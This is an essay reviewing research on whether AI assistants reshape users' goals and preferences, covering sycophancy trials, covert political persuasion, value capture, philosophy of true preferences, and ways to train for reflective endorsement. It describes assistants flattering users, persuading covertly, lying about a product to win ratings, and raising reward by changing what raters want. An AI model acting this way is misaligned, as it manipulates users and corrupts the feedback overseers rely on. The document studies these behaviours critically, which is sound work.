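If an assistant displaced anything, friendship would be a likely candidate. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) first asked people what they wanted from a chatbot and from those close to them. People looked to friends and family much more than to AI for understanding and recognition, but to both about equally for information. The researchers then assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with an agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant, or to use no assistant.

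People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. The agreeable assistant weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) compared with the neutral one. Its users were also a little less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral assistant.

This shift toward the assistant could be an early sign that people who value being understood by friends are starting to value it less. But participants spent as much time with other people as before and felt about as well understood by them. The shift also appeared early and then persisted, so participants may have quickly revised their view of what a chatbot can do. Someone who expected a search engine but learned that the chatbot was a good listener may sensibly turn to it more often.

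*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant that knows its user has more influence. For five days, 992 people sought relationship advice from a model that remembered their earlier conversations, one that had their answers to a long questionnaire, or one that had neither. Changes in how close people felt to the model and how useful they found it came more from repeated use than from personalization. Seeking advice from AI could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other people. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so some of the change over time may have come from answering the same questions every day.

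The largest correlations between chatbot use and people's social lives are the hardest to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and someone whose relationship is falling apart may both become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more as a result.

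Average use stayed at a little over five minutes a day throughout the trial, so there was no general sign that people came to want more. This may be because the study required five minutes a day and many people probably stopped there. The evidence is mixed on whether personal conversations create dependence. In this trial, people assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything, whereas in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, personal conversations increased reliance compared with political ones.

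### Following advice

An assistant can change what people do without changing what they want. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% followed it.

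A man who takes a chatbot's advice about asking for a promotion presumably wanted the promotion already. High rates of following advice therefore show influence over how people pursue their ends, but not over the ends themselves unless the advice was about what to aim for. The rates are also self-reported, and some people may have counted things they would have done anyway.

The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse, by 0.09 on the researchers' combined score, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. This is weak evidence that the advice fell short, since a person can make a good decision about a sick parent without feeling better three weeks later. It also provides little evidence about the effects of training, because both groups used the same model.

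### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence against large, lasting changes comes from politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

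Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the covert effect kept growing at the same rate for a year, it would reach about 0.22 standard deviations, well below the effect of one open conversation.

The open conversation's strong effect fits other research. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Its advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. A chatbot that discusses tariffs only if they come up while someone plans a holiday has far fewer chances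 to present that much information.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. One reason, according to Velez and colleagues, is that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Most people don't ask an assistant to change their political views.

Some effects of such conversations do last for weeks. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI could strengthen those views. This suggests that a sycophantic assistant may not strengthen the opinions it backs, which is mildly reassuring. However, Ibrahim and colleagues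 cite a study in which even one conversation with a sycophantic assistant made people's political views more extreme.

### Why political opinions may be a poor guide

The 0.034 is an average over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including anyone who never raised economic policy, a subject people rarely need an assistant's help with. If only one person in ten raised it, the effect on those people would have been about 0.34, nearly as large as that of the open conversation. The average is the right number for judging the danger to an election, but it could badly understate the effect for subjects people bring to assistants every day, such as their work and relationships.

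People also willingly start conversations about their own lives. The barrier that Velez and colleagues describe is much lower for a student who asks an assistant whether she should give up on writing, because she has invited it to persuade her.

Political opinions and personal ends also differ in how much support they have. A voter's view of a tax may be reinforced by a party, a newspaper and several relatives, while a student's private ambition to write may depend only on the student's own enthusiasm. But some ends are much firmer than any opinion about tax. Few parents, for example, would stop caring about their children because a chatbot kept changing the subject. The political result could therefore understate an assistant's influence on ends like the student's ambition and overstate its influence on firmer ones.

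The most important difference is that the covert chatbot argued, while an assistant that writes the student's essays doesn't need to argue against learning to write. If her ends change, it will probably be because she practices less, gets used to having essays finished for her, and gradually stops thinking of writing as something she does. We can't learn much about that from an experiment on arguments, however long it runs.

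### Value capture without a score

Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simplified outside expression of a value comes to dominate someone's reasoning, seems to fit this kind of gradual change. But his best-known examples involve a visible score, such as a step count or a school's rank, and ChatGPT usually doesn't give the student a score for her writing that she could try to raise.

An assistant can offer a user a ready-made value in words. Nguyen counts it as capture when someone who hasn't yet worked out her own values adopts a ready-made one to avoid the trouble of doing so. This would include a student who asks what she should want from a career, receives five priorities and plans the next ten years around them. Unlike a ranking, though, the priorities can change when she objects to them. She can say that the third sounds like something her father would want and ask for another.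 Once she starts adjusting the priorities to suit herself, Nguyen would no longer call it capture.

Application capture fits assistants better. This is when a person's stated value stays the same, but an outside standard decides particular cases. The student would still say she wants to write well, but she would come to treat finishing an essay as writing well, and would count a week as good if her essays were finished and read smoothly.

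Simplified goals can also help people. *The Value of Value Capture* accepts Nguyen's worry but defends turning some goals into games, with modest examples such as getting fitter or sharing housework more fairly. A step target works because it is hard to raise the count without walking. Counting finished essays used to work the same way, because even a student who cared only about finishing had to write them, and she improved a little by doing so. With an assistant, she can finish an essay without writing it, so the standard she has used since school can stop tracking her progress within a week, without any change in what she values.

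At that point she may notice and start judging herself differently, which would make finished essays a proxy she controls. Or she may not notice. The Turkish students who practiced math with ordinary GPT-4 didn't think they had learned less, although their exam results were worse. But they may have misjudged how much they had learned without changing what they counted as learning. Colleges also reward finished essays with grades, so some students may have started judging themselves by finished essays before they used an assistant. Researchers have barely tested any of this.

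### How to test it

The trial proposed in the first section would measure how well students write alone. To test for application capture, researchers would also need to learn how students judge their own work and what they freely choose.

Suppose researchers recruited first-year students who say they want to become better writers. For a year, one group would use an assistant trained on immediate ratings, another would use one trained on how well its users later write unaided, and a third would write without AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size between two groups, the researchers would need roughly 400 students in each group, plus extra to cover dropouts.

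Once a term, the researchers would ask each student for a short, ungraded piece with no deadline. She could have the assistant finish it or spend an hour getting comments on her own draft. The researchers would also show her an essay that an assistant had written for her months earlier and ask what it had done for her. Her responses would help separate explanations that predict the same behavior the night before a deadline.

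| Explanation | What she says she wants | What she chooses with no deadline | What she says the old essay did for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was under pressure | To write well | Comments on her draft | It saved her an evening |
| Application capture | To write well | The finished piece | It made her a better writer |
| Her stated end has changed | To get essays done | The finished piece | It got the work done |

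Real students won't fit these patterns so neatly. A student might choose the finished piece because she is tired, or praise the old essay because she doesn't want to look foolish. A single answer would therefore mean little. It would be more useful to compare how often the second and third patterns appear with each assistant.

Asking people about their ends can also change them. *Constructive Alignment* points out that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. A student who writes "I want to be a good writer" in September may try harder because she wrote it. The researchers could ask only a random half of each group for a detailed statement of their ends at the start, then see whether the two halves differ by summer.

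Researchers could then read a student's September statement back to her and offer the choice again. If she now asks for comments on her draft, she had only lost sight of an aim that still mattered to her, and a developer could easily fix that with an occasional reminder. If she says she no longer cares about writing, the researchers should ask why, because she may have discovered that she prefers chemistry.

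The group without AI would be the hardest to maintain, since its members would watch their classmates finish in minutes. Losing some members would make it harder to tell whether assistants change people's ends at all. It would do less to weaken the comparison between the two assistants, which is the one relevant to how developers should train them.

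## Is there a truer set of wants behind what users approve of?

Much of this discussion has judged assistants by what users would want on reflection, or by goals they state in calmer moments. Someone who defends user approval as the standard can object that this replaces the user's judgment with someone else's. On this view, when a student asks for an essay, gets one and clicks thumbs-up, neither a company nor a philosopher has the standing to decide that she really wanted something else.

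### The charge of paternalism

The objection is that developers should train on approval and let people work out for themselves what to want, because users know far more about their own lives than a developer does and approval is something they actually express. Any other standard requires someone, usually a company with interests of its own, to decide which of a user's moods counts and how much she would have to know before her opinion mattered. Adults are also entitled to make choices that others think are poor, as some of those who protested the loss of GPT-4o might have said.

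The weak point is the assumption that training on approval means deferring to the user. The student's assistant learned mostly from other people's choices, so it gives her what they tended to like. The developer also chose when to ask for a rating and what to ask. *LLMs as Oracles* found that adding a purpose to the question can change which answer most people prefer, and neither version is neutral. Similarly, a developer who collects ratings in the first minute favors what the student wants at one in the morning over what she will want at the end of term.

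Respecting her choice also doesn't require treating her approval as the measure of success. An assistant can write the essay whenever she asks, even if its developer judges the assistant by something else.

However, this reply shows only that approval has no special authority. There may still be nothing better behind it.

### An inner agent nobody has found

Economists had a similar argument about shoppers and savers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize a common way of handling choices that seem irrational. In one experiment they describe, students given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. In another, workers picked a free snack to eat a week later, and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when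 most were probably hungrier.

Many behavioral economists treat such choices as mistakes. They try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control, and count that as what the person really prefers. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, whose decisions our psychology distorts. No psychological theory explains how such an agent would reach its decisions.

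They illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but makes no errors and never gives in to temptation. He knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But those facts may not settle how much enjoyment is worth giving up for health. If they don't, he can take whatever is at the front without making a mistake, and Joe has no hidden preference to discover.

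The argument is convincing about cake and fruit, but it does not show that hidden preferences are of no use in judging how well people fare. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that someone who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity has probably made a mistake. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom they had criticized, replied that we can often identify mistakes without assuming an inner agent. If a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one, her own attitudes count against the next binge. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), acknowledges that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticize.

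The student looks more like this woman than like Joe if she has said she wants to write and regrets the essays she didn't write. If she has never thought about it, she may be more like Joe, and a developer who claims to know what she really wants is inventing an answer.

### Wanting to want something else

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a way to rank a person's wants without positing a second self inside her, because people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. Sider's teaching notes, *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*, define a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be your will, meaning the desire that leads you to act. On this account, the student has a complaint about her own approval if she wants to act on her ambition but keeps acting on the deadline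 instead. Her classmate has no such complaint because he is content to be moved by the deadline.

But a desire about a desire is still a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should have more authority. The student may want to be moved by ambition only because her father admired novelists. We could ask whether she wants to have that second-order desire, but the same question would then arise about this third desire. The account is more useful for noticing that a person's desires conflict than for deciding which of them should prevail.

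### What she would want if she knew more

Other philosophers and economists instead define a person's truer wants by what they would want with better information. John Harsanyi held that a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Richard Brandt called desires rational if they would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of you would want you to want in your actual position. His version avoids giving the real person wants that suit only their informed self. A fully informed student might already write well and have no use for beginners' exercises herself, but she could still want the real student to do them.

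These accounts can be defended well against the charge of paternalism when a want rests on a factual mistake. Suppose the student believes that reading a polished essay teaches her as much as writing a rough one. If she would stop asking for finished essays once she knew this was false, the standard for judging her request comes from her own goal and a fact about learning.

The answer is less clear when the facts don't settle the matter. Vivid information can change a desire without showing that anything was wrong with it, as when a detailed film about surgery puts someone off an operation she needs. Nobody can fully know both what it is like to be a novelist and what it is like to be a contented chemist, and then compare the two neutrally. Like SuperReasoner, the fully informed student might find both lives good and have no decisive reason to choose either.

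### Sour grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines how wants arise. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. Wanting what you can't have is unpleasant, so the preference changes without the person noticing. If the student stops practicing, becomes embarrassed by her own sentences, and concludes that writing never mattered much, her contentment is poor evidence that the assistant served her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the same concern about people whose preferences have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

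But adapting to limits is often wise. A runner with ruined knees who learns to love swimming has lost nothing by giving up running as an ambition, and Elster distinguishes deliberate changes like this from the fox's. The two can look the same from outside, though. A partial test is to offer the student the choice again, as in the trial proposed earlier, but with a patient tutor who puts writing back within her reach. If her interest returned, she had probably been talking herself out of it.

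### When the want isn't there yet

In all of these accounts, the truer want either already exists or would emerge with better thinking. But Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that people often come to an assistant before they have worked out what they want. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and the broom floods the room. A student may ask for a draft before she has a view on the topic. The assistant then chooses the argument, structure and tone, and her later thinking starts from those choices. Someone who asks how to be more productive may not yet have realized that he is burnt out.

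If that is right, the usual remedy, asking clarifying questions, will sometimes fail because the user doesn't have the answers. Jo and colleagues tested two assistants trained for longer conversations, using a handful of scenarios and judging the results themselves. One assistant often produced polished work too early, while the other tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. The researchers want assistants to infer what stage a person has reached and leave more decisions to the person in the early stages.

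That inference could go wrong too. The classmate knows exactly what he wants and would find the questions tiresome. Some people discover what they think by reading a bad draft and disagreeing with it, so a finished essay doesn't always cut their thinking short.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues more generally that people can't always put the values behind their preferences on a single scale. Someone choosing between a poor democracy and a rich country without political freedom may have no preference to satisfy. More information corrects mistakes, but it doesn't settle what an assistant should do when a person's values change. The paper therefore proposes holding AI to the standards of a good assistant, who helps people choose without pretending to know which option is best and lets their values develop without manipulating them.

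This description is appealing, but people disagree about what a good assistant does. A strict tutor and an obliging secretary can both be good at their jobs. The paper leaves the standard for society to negotiate, so the question of whose judgment counts remains, but it is now about what the assistant's job is rather than what the user wants.

### Which student counts?

This question is harder to answer when an assistant changes what people want, because it can raise its score by changing the people who rate it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using models in which how a person scores outcomes depends on their state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter.

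In a small example with invented numbers, the student has six assignments, and for each one the assistant either coaches her or writes the essay. Her earlier self, who wants to write, values coaching at 2 and a finished essay at −1. After the assistant writes the first essay, she becomes a later self who values coaching at −1 and a finished essay at 3.

| Who judges | Coaching all six times | Six finished essays |
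|---|---|---|
| The earlier self throughout | 12 | −6 |
| Whichever self she is at the time | 12 | 14 |
| The self she ends up as | 12 | 18 |

Coaching scores higher under the first rule and the essays score higher under the other two, although the student begins by wanting to write in every case. The result under the second rule depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Coaching wins by 6 to 5 over three assignments, but the essays win by 11 to 10 over five, because the change in her then has enough time to make up the difference. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem, since the system then fails to account for later harms. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary preference training to the third rule, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them.

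One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows the danger of siding with the earlier self. In it, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, and his assistant could encourage him to become one, but he will hate it once he does. If the assistant kept serving that first ambition, it would keep him miserable for the sake of something he no longer wants. The same could happen to the student if a coach kept holding her to what she said at 18.

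Another rule gives both selves a veto. The assistant may do only what no possible self would rate below having no assistant. Among those options, it picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. In the example, the rule allows the assistant to provide two, three or four finished essays and coaching for the rest. But if each self rates the help she dislikes at −3, the rule allows no mixture, and the assistant must leave her alone. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all, and each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be much use.

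### Growth and erosion

We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the change was good. Suppose a bored teenager dislikes his first poetry lesson and loves the fifth. We could give his earlier and later selves the same numbers as the student's and conclude that his teacher had done him a great favor. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by keeping a model's structure and changing the story it represents.

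The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* describes mathematics, art and friendship as practices, in which doing the thing well tends to make you better at it and at judging what doing it well means. A student who starts out wanting good grades and comes to care about rhythm has acquired a new want through writing, and she can explain what her earlier self was missing. If she loses interest because she no longer writes, she has learned nothing about writing that would justify the change, and she may have become a worse judge of what she gave up.

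This helps with the student, but it isn't enough. A man who spends his evenings on conspiracy forums also gets better by the forum's standards and can explain what his earlier self was missing, but his explanation is false. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that an assistant should at least not add to the factual errors on which people's preferences rest. It would also limit how far and how fast an assistant may shift what someone wants, compared with a baseline such as a human tutor. Limiting the speed would slow the teenager's discovery of poetry as much as the student's loss of interest, and the paper admits that someone still has to decide which changes are improvements.

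### People who choose to defer

Some users knowingly and gladly hand decisions to an assistant. A man tired of thinking about dinner can let an assistant plan his meals for a year. On Frankfurt's account there is nothing wrong with his will, since he wants to be someone who doesn't think about dinner. He can also tell whether he has eaten well, and he can take the job back. Handing over decisions about whom to trust is riskier, because someone who stops making them may lose the ability to tell whether the assistant is making them well.

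People can also defer to their own earlier decisions. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The student might likewise say in September that the assistant must never write an essay for her, however much she begs.

At one in the morning, she begs the assistant to set aside her rule. If it always obeys the latest request, the rule is useless, but if it always refuses, it may be refusing someone who has changed her mind for good reasons or has spent the evening in a hospital with her mother. The assistant could have asked her in September how she wanted to be able to change the rule. She might have chosen to require a day's notice, except in emergencies.

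## Can training target what users would endorse on reflection?

The student can agree with her assistant in September on how it should handle a request she might make in December, but a developer training one assistant for millions of people can't negotiate with each of them. No signal directly records what people would approve of after thinking it over, so training for reflective endorsement also needs a proxy. Developers could collect ratings after people have seen how the help turned out, question them months later, track goals they set beforehand, let them choose the kind of help they get, interview them about their values, or write a standard and train the assistant to meet it.

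### Ratings after the results

In the shopping trial, feedback given after a simulated purchase produced a better adviser than feedback given right after the conversation. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that someone who rates advice immediately must predict how things will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. A chatbot that falsely promises an 8K television gets a good rating at first because the buyer expects a good picture, but the lie no longer helps its rating once the buyer has seen the television.

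Waiting for real results is slow, and giving people bad advice to see what happens is unethical, so the researchers simulated the results. A large language model played the shopper, chose a product, was told whether it met the shopper's requirement, and then picked the better of two conversations. The researchers gathered 11,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice. The simulation can be useful despite mistakes, as long as the part that predicts the outcome has no access to what the chatbot said, because the chatbot then can't improve the predicted outcome by making favorable claims.

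The researchers also measured how well the human shoppers did, separately from how satisfied they were. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying one that met it scored the lowest available price divided by the price paid. Shoppers averaged 0.43 with the version trained on hindsight and −0.16 with the version trained on immediate feedback, so the second group would have done better on average by buying nothing. Shoppers' immediate ratings tracked these scores when the assistant had been trained on hindsight, but had no significant relation to them when it had been trained on immediate feedback.

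Even in hindsight, though, people may not know what they missed. Shoppers who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so a chatbot would not have been marked down for talking someone out of a good purchase. In a simulation, the evaluator can see what the shopper missed, and ratings matched real benefit more closely when the researchers supplied all the facts. But a real student who accepts finished essays never sees how she would have written after a term of coaching.

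The theory behind the method also treats the user's preferences as fixed, which is reasonable for a shopper who needs a certain screen. For the student, hindsight would remove the reward for misleading her about results, but not the reward for changing which results she cares about.

### Asking months later

Where nobody can simulate the outcome, a company could ask users later how things turned out. Anderson and colleagues propose that training include measures taken over time, in particular sustained progress toward goals and reduced regret. A company might ask a random sample of users about regrets three months after a conversation, then train a model to predict those regrets from the conversation. The assistant would be rewarded in part for low predicted regret.

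The people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the company asks 10,000 users, and 1,000 of them (10%) regret the help they got. Many of those 1,000 have left for a competitor or would rather not think about it, so only 10% of them reply, compared with 20% of everyone else. The company receives 100 replies from people with regrets and 1,800 from people without. It measures regret at 100/1,900, or 5.3%, about half the real figure.

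If reply rates were the same for every kind of help, this error would make regret look too low everywhere, but the help that caused more of it would still look worse. The ranking can reverse when reply rates differ. Suppose those figures are for finished essays, and that coaching leaves only 6% of users with regrets. These users are irritated and glad to say so, and 30% of them reply. The company gets 180 regretful replies out of 2,060, or 8.7%. An assistant trained on these numbers would shift toward finished essays, although they cause more regret. Such training would favor any kind of help whose unhappy users keep quiet, including help that makes them stop using the assistant altogether.

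A company could correct much of this by paying a random sample of the silent users to answer. In the essay example, 8,100 people didn't reply, and 900 of them (11%) have regrets. Interviewing 400 of the 8,100 would find about 44 people with regrets. Combining the interviews with the original replies, weighted by the size of each group, brings the estimate back to about 10%, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points.

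That is precise enough to expose the bias but not to choose between similar versions of an assistant. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 9% regret rate from a 10% one, a company would need to survey about 13,500 users of each version, even if everyone replied. The largest companies have enough users for that.

Tracing regret to a particular answer is harder. By December the student has had dozens of conversations with the assistant, worked with a writing teacher and perhaps had a bad flu, so the company can't tell from her regret which October reply was to blame. Delayed questions are therefore better suited to comparing whole versions of an assistant, assigned to users at random, than to scoring single replies. They also require the company to keep old conversations linked to users so it can contact them later, and someone who asked for advice during a divorce may not want a message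 about it in the spring.

### Goals the user sets first

People can forget what they were hoping for, so regret has no fixed reference point unless they write down a goal beforehand. A developer could show this goal to the assistant and the preference model, so that both evaluate answers against it, or could reward the assistant later according to how much progress the user has made toward it.

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, tested an assistant that helped people set such goals. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults, nearly all in Britain or the United States, to three groups, and everyone set three career goals for the coming month. One group just typed in their goals. Another first spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their background, their priorities and the work that energized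 them. The third discussed similar topics with "Leon," a career coach built on Claude, for about 22 minutes on average.

Two weeks later, 323 people who had passed the attention checks came back and rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.02 for those with no support, 3.34 for those who had answered the written questions, and 3.45 for those who had talked to Leon. Leon's advantage over no support was 0.33 standard deviations. Its advantage over the written questions was 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

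Right after setting their goals, participants were more willing to recommend the coach than the questionnaire, by 0.52 standard deviations, but after two weeks the difference was no longer statistically significant. A company that relied on the early ratings would have greatly overestimated what conversation added to a form that costs almost nothing to run. The early ratings still had some value, since across the whole sample they had a correlation of 0.30 with the progress people later reported.

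The trial also shows why rewarding progress toward a goal is risky. Leon helped write the goals that the researchers later used to measure its success. Its users' goals averaged 2.04 on a 0-to-4 scale of specificity, compared with 0.85 for the questionnaire. Specific goals are easier to act on and to score. But an assistant trained on progress could learn to suggest goals that people would have met anyway, replacing "write well" with "hand in three essays." Nothing suggests that Leon did this. It had not been trained on progress, and the groups found their goals about equally difficult.

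The coach's clearest advantage over the questionnaire was that it made people feel more accountable for what they did next. Schimpf and colleagues think this helped people make progress. It may also have led people to report more progress than they had made, since nobody checked their reports. The coach did not make people's goals feel more their own, as the three groups scored about the same on a measure of how far they pursued their goals out of interest and conviction instead of pressure.

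*Putting AI into career coaching* (Ebner, Hofer and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial with 82 people. A scripted career chatbot reduced negative feelings over three weeks, and people with fewer negative feelings afterwards tended to have clearer career goals. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so other kinds of structured attention might have worked as well.

Goals set in advance also go out of date. If the student becomes interested in chemistry in November, an assistant still rewarded for progress on her September writing goal has an incentive to steer her back to writing. She needs to be able to revise the goal, but then the assistant can get more reward by suggesting an easier one. A developer could at least record who first proposed each change and give no reward for progress toward a goal the assistant had made easier.

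### Choosing a coach

Users could choose the kind of help they want instead of describing a goal. Anderson and colleagues propose letting people choose a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and having the assistant explain why whenever it pushes back. They also call for ways to challenge people constructively without paternalism, but they leave the details of these proposals to others.

Training could use the user's choice of a concierge or a coach as a label. Raters would judge a reply to "write my essay" by a different standard for each, and the preference model would learn separate scores. This would partly solve the problem of fitting one score to people with different ends, such as the student and her classmate, at almost no cost and with no delay.

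But people may leave the setting unchanged, or switch to the concierge late at night. Some will also choose a coach and dislike being coached. In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) recruited 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to change jobs or get divorced. Participants first wrote down their thoughts unaided, then had at least ten exchanges with one of two chatbots that asked questions and refused to give advice. Both chatbots ran on the same model with the same broad aims, but one also kept a running map of the person's thoughts, sorted into inner feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. It used the map to ask about whatever the person had neglected or only touched on.

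Of those who used the chatbot with the map, 72% agreed that it had helped them bring different sides of the decision together, compared with 44% for the other chatbot. The two were about equally good at helping people elaborate on their thoughts. These are again ratings from the end of a session. Participants didn't have to reach a decision, and the researchers didn't follow up on what they did, so we can't tell whether either chatbot led to choices that people would stand by. Ten participants said they had wanted advice or were frustrated that the chatbot only asked questions. Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest that future systems might let users switch between questions and advice, though they worry about advice that comes too early in a high-stakes decision.

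A label also doesn't guarantee the behavior. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined the conversations from a trial by an overlapping team. In that trial, young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly identical questions on a static form. The larger of its two studies recruited 277 people, of whom 224 finished. Chatbot users ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful, with a somewhat weaker sense of purpose in life. They were also more flexible about their careers and, a month later, exploring them more widely.

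In the larger study, the researchers told the chatbot not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions. It praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its turns, or about a third excluding brief openers such as "Great." It challenged them in 1.2% of its turns, and more than half of the participants were never challenged over the four days. In the smaller study, where the instructions didn't mention challenge, the chatbot challenged people in 1.1% of its turns.

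Being pressed to choose was linked to how people fared, but the praise had no detectable link. When someone hesitated between two options, the chatbot almost always asked again, and the commitments it then obtained were the most weakly worded. People who received more demands to choose ended with more doubt, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt. This was the only one of 32 such tests to hold up, it rests on 107 people, and indecisive people attracted more demands. Nepal and colleagues therefore call pressure to choose the best-supported explanation, but not a proven cause.

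Extra doubt isn't obviously bad, either. A 24-year-old who leaves the program less sure about law school may have wasted four days or avoided three expensive years. Developers would treat every such case as a failure if they rewarded commitment and as a success if they rewarded openness. Only the person's later view of the decision would help settle which it was.

Together, the two career trials modestly support using assistants as reflective partners. Questions seem to help people, but conversation wasn't clearly better than a form in either trial at moving people toward their goals or settling their plans. The researchers gave existing models instructions and didn't train them on what participants later thought, so neither trial tests training.

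### Values drawn out by interview

Goals concern what a person wants to get done, but an interviewer can also ask what matters to them about how they do it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria people use in making choices, and that matter to them for more than instrumental reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend needs it to be open and wants it to allow some intimacy, but only intimacy is a value in this sense.

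To build what they call a moral graph, the researchers first have a chatbot interview people about what an assistant should attend to in answering a particular request. The chatbot writes the result on a card. For a religious girl who asks about abortion, the criteria included whether the answer encourages her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and whether it helps her find people with more wisdom and experience. Participants then compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation. The researchers store each judgment in the graph as a link from one card to the other.

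They tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three requests chosen to be divisive. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if other participants hadn't judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion themselves, often ranked near the top, although no one had designated these people as experts.

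Agreement on that scale about such requests is encouraging. But feeling well represented is also a form of approval, given at the end of a pleasant conversation with a chatbot. It doesn't show that the card captured what the person cares about, or that an assistant guided by the graph would help anyone live by those values. Klingefjord and colleagues leave the training to future work. A language model could compare answers to a request using the wisest values for that kind of request, and the assistant could be trained on those comparisons.

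Such an assistant would aim at what other people judged wise, and the user might disagree. If most participants thought that a student who asks for an essay should get help finding her own argument, a classmate who only wants the credit would get the same help. More detailed descriptions of the situation could distinguish the two students. A private interview with each user would distinguish them better, but the company would then have a record of what every user cares about.

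People do seem to find such conversations clarifying. Wen and Ma (2026), in *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, report that AI guidance improved value clarity, authenticity and sense of agency in a study of 111 Chinese university students, whereas a questionnaire improved their wise reasoning. But *Reflective Agency*, which examined six AI journaling apps and how users responded to them, concludes that too much automation can weaken people's agency. If the student accepts a statement of her values because it sounds better than anything she would have written, the interviewer has given her values instead of finding out which ones she holds.

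### Written standards

All of these methods need something from users, but a company can also write down how an assistant should treat people's ends and train it accordingly. In the usual method, as Klingefjord and colleagues describe it, a language model uses a short list of principles to compare answers in place of human raters. The model in effect predicts what users would endorse, without anyone asking them.

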